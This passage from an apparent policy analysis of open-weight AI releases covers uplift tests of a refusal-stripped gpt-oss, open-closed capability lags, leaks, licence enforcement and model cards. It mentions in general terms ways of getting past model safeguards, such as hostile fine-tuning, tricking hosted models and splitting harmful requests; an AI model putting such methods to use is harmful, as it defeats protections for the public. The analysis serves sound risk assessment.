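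They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High". In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and scored lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web search. But on most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss.

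The cybersecurity training achieved little. The modified model still performed worse than o3, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but did not significantly advance the frontier, which contributed to its decision to publish the model.

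The conclusion seems sound for the models of that summer. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and its substitutes. But they used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. Most tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and nobody measured whether real novices got further with the model's help.

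Comparing gpt-oss with o3 helps show whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms, but o3 was not a full substitute for it. OpenAI could monitor and ban o3's users, so someone who wanted to work unobserved for a year would have preferred a weaker model on their own machine.

The study estimated c at one moment, and an assessor would have to find N, p and t elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if none was a clear jump. They thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at the same pace.

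### How far open models trail closed ones

The t in the formula depends on how soon a substitute appears. The usual evidence is the lag between closed and open models, which is the time from a closed model's release until an open one performs about as well.

AISI measured this for cyber skills in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In one of AISI's longer simulated attacks, a model had to break through a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. CAISI (2026), a US government testing body, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, but matched its overall capability with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

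In October the research group Epoch AI tested the successor model, GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months. In December the engineer Sebastian Raschka published estimates for general capability, which HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises. He used the same version of a popular index throughout so that he could compare models from different years.

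| Source | Date | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December |

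Some of the spread comes from the date of measurement. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A figure taken on the day of a strong open release will look small. The choice of model matters too. By Raschka's method, Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out.

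How well open models perform depends heavily on the kind of task. They score above 80 per cent on OSWorld, an established test of computer use, but the best of them reaches only 55.1 per cent on a harder successor, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026). On *NIBench* (2026), a set of brain-imaging tasks, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the instructions spelled out the method, and by 0.291 when the models had to choose the method themselves. Brain imaging is very different from hacking, but if the pattern also holds for hacking, having to use an open model would set untrained people back more than standard tests suggest, because they cannot supply the missing method.

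Scores also depend on how much effort goes into getting the best performance from a model. According to The Decoder, the research group Lyptus, which puts open models 5.7 months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, found that letting one closed model produce five times as much text raised the length of tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5. AISI did not tune the open models for best performance and says its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

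Most estimates of the lag compare models running on large hosted systems, so they understate the lag for someone who has to run the model at home. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimates the general lag at 4.4 months on that basis. But Tom's Hardware points out that, in Mozilla's own figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

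### How much time one developer buys

A company with one of the best closed models can expect that withholding it will keep a cyber capability from becoming openly available for roughly four to seven months, if other developers keep publishing as they have. This estimate could easily be wrong for the next model. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI says its July figures do not predict how soon open models will match those jumps. The best evidence of a trend here is AISI's own series, in which the lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. AISI's figure of four months in July and Epoch's of six or seven in October come from different tests, so the difference between them does not show that the lag grew.

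If the leading open developer withholds a model, the capability stays out of circulation only until the next open developer catches up. The delay therefore depends on the developer's lead over other open developers, not on the lag between open and closed models. Withholding a model that is no better than existing open ones causes no delay. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open model. Moonshot had announced the weights of Kimi K3 for the end of July. If K3 was at least as good at hacking, withholding GLM-5.2 would have delayed open access to that level of hacking capability by about six weeks.

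When several developers reason this way, each can point to the others' coming releases, conclude that its own restraint would achieve little, and publish. If they all withheld, they would gain much more time than the sum of their individual estimates. The value of t should therefore be larger for a law that binds every developer in a market than for one company's decision, although developers abroad still limit it.

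### Leaks and copying

Withheld weights are sometimes stolen or leaked. In October 2022 intruders stole the image model of the company NovelAI and circulated it online. In January 2024 someone posted a compressed version of an unreleased model by the French developer Mistral, and its chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 was different because Meta had already sent the weights to approved researchers. NovelAI and Mistral were both small at the time, and two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The largest developers now have far more to lose and presumably guard their weights better, but they also attract more capable thieves. A spy agency that steals a model has no reason to announce it, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

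A public leak raises p for every class at once, whereas a quiet theft gives the model to one organised group. In the worked example, a 5 per cent chance that the weights appear online after six months would add 0.05 × 6 × 25.45, or about 7.6 units, to the exposure under withholding. That is much more than the 0.6 units from theft but far less than the 305.4 units from publishing. The leak would add nothing if a substitute had already appeared at month four.

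Rivals can also copy a withheld model's abilities through distillation, as the Trump administration accused Chinese labs of doing. The labs may have needed less help from distillation than their accusers think. But to the extent that it works, a developer that withholds its weights and sells hosted access helps rivals build a substitute, which shortens t.

Hosted access still leaves some exposure, because a customer may trick the model into answering or split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what such a customer could extract. The provider can catch some of these customers, so the exposure is smaller than with published weights, but an assessor who sets it to zero overstates how much withholding prevents.

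### Does restriction push misuse out of sight?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative can reduce what authorities see more than it reduces the risk, because users turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. He expects fewer users to do this if governments pair restrictions with monitored, subsidised cloud access, though those who want to evade oversight still would.

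His evidence comes from other fields. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their employer had prohibited. These examples show that people get round rules when they badly want something or when the rule is merely inconvenient, but not that anyone moved somewhere less visible because a developer kept its weights private.

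The argument is strongest against a ban on using existing open models, since a company that can no longer run a Chinese model openly may do so secretly. It is much weaker against a developer's decision not to publish, because users of a hosted model are far easier to monitor than people who run downloaded weights.

A related objection is that withholding has become pointless. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued this in June 2026, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance was urging organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Some later evidence supports it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 can turn a published security fix for Firefox into a working attack before users receive the update, for roughly $1,000 a time. Withholding one more model of similar strength therefore does very little to prevent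 attacks of that kind.

But a delay can be valuable even if it is certain to end. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools without safeguards. A month of exposure before those repairs does more damage than a month afterwards. The formula counts both months equally, so it undervalues withholding when the early months are the most dangerous. Assessors can correct for this by giving those months more weight.

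The value of the delay depends on whether defenders use it. A software company with early access to a strong model might fix many flaws in its software in four months, but a hospital that installs updates once a year would gain almost nothing. Anyone who defends withholding as a way to gain time should be able to say who will use that time and what they will finish in it.

### What an assessor can count

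Nobody can observe exposure directly. An assessor has to work from things that leave a trace, and each of them gives a distorted picture.

Download counts are the easiest measure of exposure to find. Hugging Face shows a running total for each model but no history, so Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, had to record the totals themselves every day from September 2024. They found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80 per cent of all downloads. From 20 days of data, they predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, or about one for every six people on Earth. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, and one downloaded copy can serve thousands of users or be passed on without any record. They also don't show how many users intend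 harm.

Derivatives show that somebody made the effort to modify a model. They are even more concentrated, with 52 of 4,121 base models accounting for 80 per cent of the fine-tuned versions that Bhandari and colleagues counted. The count relies on names and tags that uploaders often leave incomplete. Hobbyists inflate it by posting many near-identical versions, and it misses anyone who modifies a model in private to misuse it.

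Hosted use is a closer measure of actual activity, but open models' share depends on whether it is measured in text, requests or money. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, the five models that processed the most text in June 2026 were all open. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that open models did not lead in the number of requests, and closed providers took 96 per cent of the money spent on models there between May and September 2025. These figures cover only paying customers of a service that can monitor them, and someone who wants to hide will run the model elsewhere.

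Published research also shows which models people use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at scientific papers that used a single family of models and found an open family in 44 per cent of those from 2026. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22 per cent and gpt-oss in 0.7 per cent. These figures are mainly useful for assessing how withholding would harm research, because they show which models scientists would lose.

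Incidents are the most direct measure of harm, but the data arrive late and seldom show which model the attacker used. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his earlier views after "Black October", a wave of serious software vulnerabilities disclosed that month. He thinks this was when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But disclosures can also rise because defenders use AI to find and report flaws. Incident records over-represent closed models, because their providers can detect and report misuse, while the developer of an open model usually never learns of it. Comparing the two totals could therefore make open models look safer only because their misuse is recorded less often.

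Counts like these are most useful for comparisons over time, such as checking whether a model's downloads fell after its developer changed the terms. They do not provide N, so an assessor has to look outside AI, to police and intelligence records of people who attempted similar attacks by other means. Those records miss anyone who would try only once a model made it easy, so N should be given as a wide range. The uncertainty does not matter if an alternative comes close enough to withholding at both ends of the range. If it does so only at the low end, the decision depends on a guess about how many dangerous people there are, and the assessor should say so.

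## Testing licence terms

A licence reduces exposure if it deters some people from trying to misuse the model, or makes a copy harder to get or keep for those who still try.

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, proposed that developers share models and code under legally enforceable conditions on their use. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, explain how they expect such licences to work. A developer can ask a court to stop a violator from using the model, and can claim damages. McDuff and colleagues think the terms deter people even if the developer rarely sues, and that companies will comply because their lawyers check the terms they accept. A licence can also give a developer grounds to ask a hosting site to take down a copy.

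McDuff and colleagues present the licence as a third option for the many researchers who would otherwise have to publish with no conditions or not publish at all. But if a nervous developer feels safe enough to publish because of a licence, the release adds exposure that withholding would have prevented.

How much a licence has to achieve depends on the harm. In the previous section's worked example, publishing created 305.4 units of exposure and withholding left 0.6. If a licence deterred one in ten of the untrained people and nobody else, it would remove 24 units and leave 281.4. To match withholding in that example, it would have to deter nearly everyone, including the organised groups. A licence looks more effective against accidents at ordinary companies, which have lawyers and something to lose.

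### What the common licences forbid

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, change and pass on a model for any purpose, provided they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a licence banning weapons work would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which rules out discrimination between fields of use.

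The Llama community licence, which Meta wrote for its own models, comes with an acceptable use policy that forbids violence and terrorism, harassment, and practising medicine or law without a licence, among other things. The licence also protects Meta's business. It places extra limits on companies above a certain number of users, and the Llama 2 version forbade using the model to improve rival language models. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, note that Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama".

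Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, put use restrictions in the licence itself. BLOOM, a language model, has a licence that forbids using the model to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. An earlier version of McDuff and colleagues' paper *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) defines an "OpenRAIL" as a RAIL that lets people use the model for anything the licence doesn't forbid, and modify and share it, as long as they pass the restrictions on.

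| | Permissive (Apache 2.0, MIT) | Llama community licence | OpenRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids stated uses | No | Yes, through a separate policy | Yes, in the licence |
| Limits large or competing businesses | No | Yes | No |
| What a derivative must carry | Licence text and notices | Meta's terms | The use restrictions |

Most models that have a licence have a permissive one. In spring 2026 the analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face for its *License Distribution on Hugging Face* and found that almost 70 per cent had no licence. Among the rest, Apache was about two and a half times as common as MIT, and OpenRAIL came third. In January 2024 RAILs had been the second most common group. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted licences between those dates and put all AI-specific licences in one category.

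| Source | Date | Models counted | Permissive or open source | AI-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | January 2024 | About 174,000 with a licence | Not comparable | RAIL 24%, Llama 2 2% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | April 2025 | 605,367 with a licence | 62.8% | 19.0% |
| RedMonk | Spring 2026 | Almost 1 million with a licence | Over two-thirds | No total given |
| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* | 2026 | The top 500 | 61.4% | No total given |

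The categories differ from row to row, so the fall from about 26 to 19 per cent is only a rough indication. The number of models under AI-specific licences more than doubled in the same period.

These shares weaken any single developer's use restriction. Since 307 of the top 500 models are under permissive terms, someone who wants to do what one licence forbids can usually pick a model whose licence doesn't mention it. The restriction can affect only people who don't bother to switch or who need something the unrestricted models can't do.

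### Whether weights have copyright

An open-source licence relies on copyright. Copying a protected work requires the owner's permission, which the licence grants on conditions. Someone who breaks a condition is copying without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). An infringement claim has the advantage of working against anyone who copies, even someone who has never dealt with the owner, but it covers only terms that limit the permission itself. For other promises in a licence, the owner has to sue for breach of contract.

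Henderson and Lemley think model weights probably have no copyright. American copyright requires a human author, and an automated process produces the weights. Even if a court found enough human authorship, it might treat the weights as a functional procedure, which copyright doesn't protect. A developer could argue that the weights are a database of its training material. But most developers took that material from the internet, and when its owners sue, the developers tend to argue that models rarely or never store copies of it. No court has settled the question. Michael Dolan, who runs legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, takes a similar view in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, where he calls a weights file "basically data".

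If copyright does not protect model weights, a downloader needs no permission to use them, and the developer cannot stop that use by withdrawing a licence. The developer can still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a company accepts Meta's terms, fine-tunes a Llama model and uploads the new model without those terms. A stranger who downloads that model has not agreed to them. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley considered other legal grounds, including the laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks, and expect little help from any of them.

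Developers may be better protected in Europe, because EU law has a separate "sui generis" right that protects investment in a database. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right can cover weights, including those of a fine-tuned model. A court would still have to accept this argument, but if it did, a developer could take legal action against people who never accepted its licence terms as well as those who did.

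In May 2026 the Linux Foundation published OpenMDW 1.1, a licence that grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together. This helps companies that want to use a model safely, because they no longer have to know which of these rights exist. The licence has no use restrictions, so it doesn't help developers prevent misuse.

Henderson and Lemley are "of two minds" about weak enforcement of licence terms. It leaves developers with fewer ways to stop harmful uses, but it also protects researchers and competitors from terms that a company has written for itself. The image generator Midjourney once warned users whose copyright infringements cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The warning appeared while researchers were investigating whether such models reproduce protected images, and Midjourney removed it after they complained.

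Some people would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid. California has combined legislation with licence terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI to make their systems add hidden marks that identify AI-made content, and to bind licensees by contract to keep that function. A provider that learns of a violation must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights. A legislature could back a restriction on weapons or surveillance in the same way, although it might as well ban the conduct directly.

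### Violations and what followed

By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its use restrictions. Companies had enforced them only by suspending accounts on hosted services. Good test cases existed, because almost all the licences for Stable Diffusion and similar image models prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, and many users made such images anyway. Lawyers' fees can't fully explain the lack of lawsuits, because some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make these images, but did so under California law, which applies whatever the licence says.

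When its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting copies. It gave up after the model had spread and some recipients began to contest the requests.

The best-known alleged violation of a use restriction also involves Meta. Chinese researchers or institutions allegedly used Llama models for military purposes, which Meta's terms explicitly prohibit. *Beyond the Binary* cites this as evidence that licence terms are hard to enforce. It is good evidence about that kind of user, since an American company has little prospect of enforcing a judgment against a foreign military. But it doesn't show how many other people the clause deterred, because projects dropped on legal advice go unreported.

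No one seems to have sued over a model licence's use restrictions since 2024. The closest case concerns a dataset. In June 2026 the music platform Jamendo sued Nvidia for allegedly training two audio models on a collection of songs that Jamendo had released for non-commercial research, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nvidia hit with US copyright suit claiming it trained AI models*. Jamendo claims copyright infringement and breach of contract, and wants at least €17.8 million of Nvidia's profits. Before suing, Jamendo sent Nvidia an invoice, and Nvidia replied that the two had never had a contract. Someone who downloads an open model could give the same answer. But Jamendo's case involves songs, which copyright plainly protects, so a victory would settle little about model weights.

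A dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 suggests that a licence can work rather better, at least as a commercial tool. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi. VentureBeat reported that an outside developer routed Cursor's traffic through their own server and within hours found the base model's name in it. A Moonshot researcher then posted that the two models split text into pieces in exactly the same way, and complained that Cursor had not respected the licence or paid. The post later disappeared. According to vc.ru's *Cursor выпустил модель Composer 2*, the licence bars commercial use in services with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor's revenue had passed $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month.

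Moonshot's official account soon contradicted the accusation, saying that Cursor had an authorised commercial arrangement through the hosting company Fireworks AI, and Cursor's co-founder called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss", according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) also says the commercial licence runs through Fireworks. The evidence supports the claim that Cursor failed to credit Kimi, but does not prove the alleged breach.

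Unlike someone misusing a model, Cursor had reason to care about the licence terms, because it needs customers' trust, has enough money to be worth suing, and may want Moonshot's next model. Detection was also partly luck, because Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model but had not yet done so for Composer 2.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 makes more use of this commercial leverage. A business that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million a year (The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*). The reported duties concern money and branding. But since most people will reach K3 through a hosting company, a developer could use such an agreement to require hosts to watch for misuse and close accounts. That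 seems more promising than a list of forbidden purposes, because it binds a few identifiable companies that have signed the agreement.

### How far restrictions travel

A careless user can follow a restriction only if they know about it. They may not know about it once other people have modified and re-uploaded the model, because a fine-tuned model keeps the original's abilities automatically, but its new page shows the licence terms only if somebody adds them.

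Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often that happens. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025, identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it, and used a program to search each licence for restrictions on harmful uses. In a check against 200 licences labelled by a person and an AI model, the program found 91 per cent of the restrictive licences, and 96 per cent of the licences it flagged were restrictive.

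The researchers then followed the restrictions from original models to their descendants. The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps, where one step is the making of one derivative. The share after *h* steps is therefore roughly

(1/2)^(h / 1.31)

which gives 59 per cent after one step, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. These values come from a curve fitted to the data, which it matches closely. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed substantial losses.

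Xu and colleagues also asked whether models were auditable, meaning that an outsider could work out from public records which terms apply to them. After one step, 38 per cent of descendants were auditable. The share then moved above and below 50 per cent for a few steps, before dropping to 26 per cent at step six and 9 per cent at step seven.

The 38 per cent and 59 per cent figures are compatible because they measure different things. A merged model may display a restriction but have another ancestor with no licence, so nobody can tell what other terms apply. A model whose MIT licence wrongly replaced a restriction can still count as auditable, because the records reveal the conflict. The first calculation also counts every pairing of an original with a descendant, whereas the second counts each descendant once.

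The "governance horizon" in the paper's title is seven steps, the point at which no more than 20 per cent of models are auditable. But an auditor who wanted to judge more than 40 per cent of models would fail at the first step. The early steps matter most in practice because most derivatives are there.

Merging makes the problem slightly worse. When a merged model had both restricted and unrestricted parents, its maker gave it a permissive licence in 6.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent when all the parents had restrictions. The difference remained after several statistical adjustments, though the researchers could not fully rule out that the models' age explains part of it.

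For comparison, Xu and colleagues examined Python packages, which list the other packages they need in machine-readable form. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of dependent packages from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through step five. They conclude that the continuing decline among AI models comes from how people derive models and isn't inevitable in open systems.

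The comparison supports that only in part. Python packages lost about as much as AI models in the first step, and the two diverge later, when the packages level off. The scales also differ, since one measures how strict a licence is and the other whether a restriction is visible. And the GPL requires people to share code, which doesn't show whether they would obey a ban on surveillance.

### Simulated remedies

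Xu and colleagues then simulated three rules that Hugging Face could impose on models with no clear licence. Under the first, a model takes on the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, it takes on its ancestors' terms only if those terms all match. The third makes a declaration mandatory. The model inherits terms where it can, and otherwise the site treats it as restricted. The table gives the average number of steps before the auditable share falls to 20 per cent, depending on how many of the unclear models the site covers.

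| Rule | 25% covered | 50% covered | 75% covered | 100% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit the strictest terms | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 | Over 30 |
| Inherit if ancestors agree | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | Over 30 |
| Mandatory declaration | 7.3 | 8.5 | 19.8 | Over 30 |

The inheritance rules have almost no effect until coverage is nearly complete, because many models have no ancestor with a clear licence to inherit. Mandatory declaration fills those gaps. At 75 per cent coverage, the results for mandatory declaration ranged from 8 steps to more than 30, depending on which models the site happened to reach.

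However, the third rule succeeds partly by definition, because it makes a model auditable by assigning it a restriction that its maker may never have written. The simulation also has no uploaders who make false declarations. Xu and colleagues think deep tracing would need more than declarations, such as signed records of a model's origin or a registry run by the hosting site. Either would help a hospital find out what it is allowed to do, but a person who strips a model's refusals and shares it privately would leave out the record.

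### Lost terms in finished software

Most people use a model through an application, which is one step further from the original licence. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced popular models from Hugging Face into 136,375 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They checked that each project's code loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment, then compared the licences. In 128,568 of 362,424 cases (35.5 per cent), the project's licence conflicted with the model's, nearly always because the project had replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Only 0.4 per cent of projects that used a model under an AI-specific licence kept that kind of licence.

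The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the terms of any AI-specific licence on the models it uses. The rate fell to 3.2 per cent with the European Commission's compatibility table, which was not designed for such licences, and to 1.1 per cent with a table from an earlier study. Many of these projects probably contain no weights, only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on that code may not have meant it to apply to the model. The researchers also found that choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts, which suggests that developers overlooked the terms more often than they deliberately broke them.

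A second audit by much the same team, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), tested the easiest duty to meet, which is including the licence text. Of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, 95.8 per cent lacked the text those licences require. Only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of applications on GitHub. Among applications using models that had both, only 5.75 per cent kept the model's notice.

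Permissive licences don't restrict harmful uses, so those missing files aren't directly dangerous. The result matters because adding a text file takes almost no effort. If developers treat a licence as a tag to pick from a menu, few are likely to study a page of prohibited uses.

All three audits measure whether licence terms are visible, not whether models are misused, so they provide almost no evidence about deterrence. A company may delete every licence file and use the model only to summarise invoices, while a fraudster may upload a derivative with every clause intact. The audits do weaken the claim that licences guide careless users, since people can't follow terms that never reach them.

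Larger companies are a partial exception, because their lawyers do check licence terms. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom AI licences create legal risk because their use restrictions are unfamiliar and hard to interpret. A cautious company may choose an Apache-licensed model instead. In that case the restriction has changed the company's conduct without preventing any harm, since the company was unlikely to cause any.

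### A test of conduct

A researcher could test whether licences change behaviour by comparing similar models before and after one developer changes its terms. DeepSeek is the best candidate because its early releases had a custom licence with use restrictions and its more recent ones use the MIT licence. The comparison would need another developer that kept the same licence for models of similar ability.

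The researcher would first choose a use that the old licence prohibited and that leaves public traces, such as derivatives advertised for harassment. People who don't know which licence applied would then judge a random sample of derivatives from each period. Suppose that the share made for the prohibited use rises from 2 to 4 per cent after DeepSeek drops the restriction, and from 2 to 3 per cent at the other developer over the same months. The estimated effect of dropping it is the difference between the two increases:

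(4 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 1 percentage point

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researcher would need about 8,400 derivatives in each of the four groups, and more if a few hobbyists uploaded many near-copies. A smaller study that found no effect would not show that licences are useless.

The larger difficulty is that DeepSeek changed its licence and its models together, and a better model attracts different users. A developer could avoid this problem by changing an existing model's licence without changing the weights. Other recent changes are less informative. Nvidia has moved to OpenMDW, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* already classed its earlier open licence as permissive, so the move probably removed few use restrictions. Kimi K3's new terms would show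 whether large hosting companies sign agreements when they have to, which is useful to know but concerns payment.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. For a model without dangerous abilities, Hugging Face could show a randomly chosen half of downloaders the usual page and ask the other half to read and accept a short list of forbidden uses. Researchers could then compare what the two groups upload over the following year. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference in prohibited uploads would be due to the extra step. The trial would still miss anyone who works in private or gets the file from a friend, so even a good result would apply mainly to people who publish what they make.

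## Testing notices and warnings

Users can ignore a notice without breaking any promise, so a notice reduces harm only if it changes what somebody does. Documentation is meant to do this from the start, by describing a model's risks and limits on the page where people download it. A defect alert goes out after someone finds a fault in a released version. A deterrent warning is meant to discourage people who may be about to misuse a model.

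A notice or warning works only if someone sends it, the right person receives and understands it, and that person then acts on it.

| Step | Documentation | Defect alert | Deterrent warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | The developer leaves out the risk | The developer doesn't know whom to write to | Nobody knows who is planning misuse |
| Received | The user downloads a derivative whose page lacks the information | The message bounces or lands in a spam folder | The person gets the file somewhere else |
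| Understood | The text is too vague to apply | The operator can't tell whether the defect affects their version | The person doesn't believe anyone can catch them |
| Acted on | The user has no time to add safeguards | A correction would interrupt the service | The person wants the result more than they fear the risk |

Losses at each step compound. If half of the people concerned receive an alert, half of those understand it and half of those act, the alert works for 12.5 per cent of people. A study that records only the last figure can't show which step needs repair. The trial court in *Playboy* had this problem when it considered why few people asked for free blocking.

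### Documentation that comes with the model

Nearly every popular model on Hugging Face has a "model card", a page where the developer describes it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. The researchers searched each card for words from 12 risk categories taken from US government guidance, and checked whether it mentioned a licence and an acceptable use policy.

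All but two of the models had a card, but only 376 cards included anything specific to safety, and only 106 models had a use policy. Alibaba had published a usage policy for its Qwen models, about a fifth of the sample, but the researchers did not count it because neither the cards nor the licences mentioned it. Someone who downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face would have had no reason to know it existed.

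Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, as download numbers explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how many safety-related words a model card contained. The developer mattered far more. Meta and Google used many such words, while Qwen used few.

Counting words tends to overstate how much safety information model cards contain. The word "capabilities" counts towards both the weapons and information security categories, so praise for a model's reasoning capabilities can count as safety information in both. By this method, 256 cards cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but some of them probably contain nothing about weapons.

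The paper's criticism of what the cards leave out is more useful. In many cards, developers warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't explain how the model was tested, what went wrong, or what kind of pressure makes the safeguards fail. They also rarely disclose which other models supplied training examples or graded answers, so a company can't tell whether its model might have picked up a fault from another one.

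*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) examines 265 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub that mentioned ethics. Most described risks only briefly, and the few suggestions for reducing them were too vague to follow. Many projects had also copied their text from one another, so whoever posted a warning may not have been thinking of that particular model.

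The 2026 paper proposes a standard "safety card". The developer would list the models that influenced the released model, describe its safety training, and report how it responded to direct harmful requests, role-play and gradual escalation over a conversation. The card would also list known failures and untested risks, and give a contact for safety concerns. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to test it again and update the card. The paper also proposes standard use policies and a version of the Apache licence that includes one.

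Much of the information in the template would help a company choosing a model for a hospital. But the template also covers how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards and which method works best. This helps a careful deployer judge how far to trust the safeguards, but it also shows a misuser which method to use. Developers could report the effort and leave out the method.

The paper responds to the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. It argues that model cards are for technically skilled readers, who can use more detail than ordinary consumers. That is a fair point, but the people who write the cards may be a bigger obstacle than the readers. Few uploaders include even the licence text that Jewitt and colleagues looked for, so many seem unlikely to complete a form several pages long.

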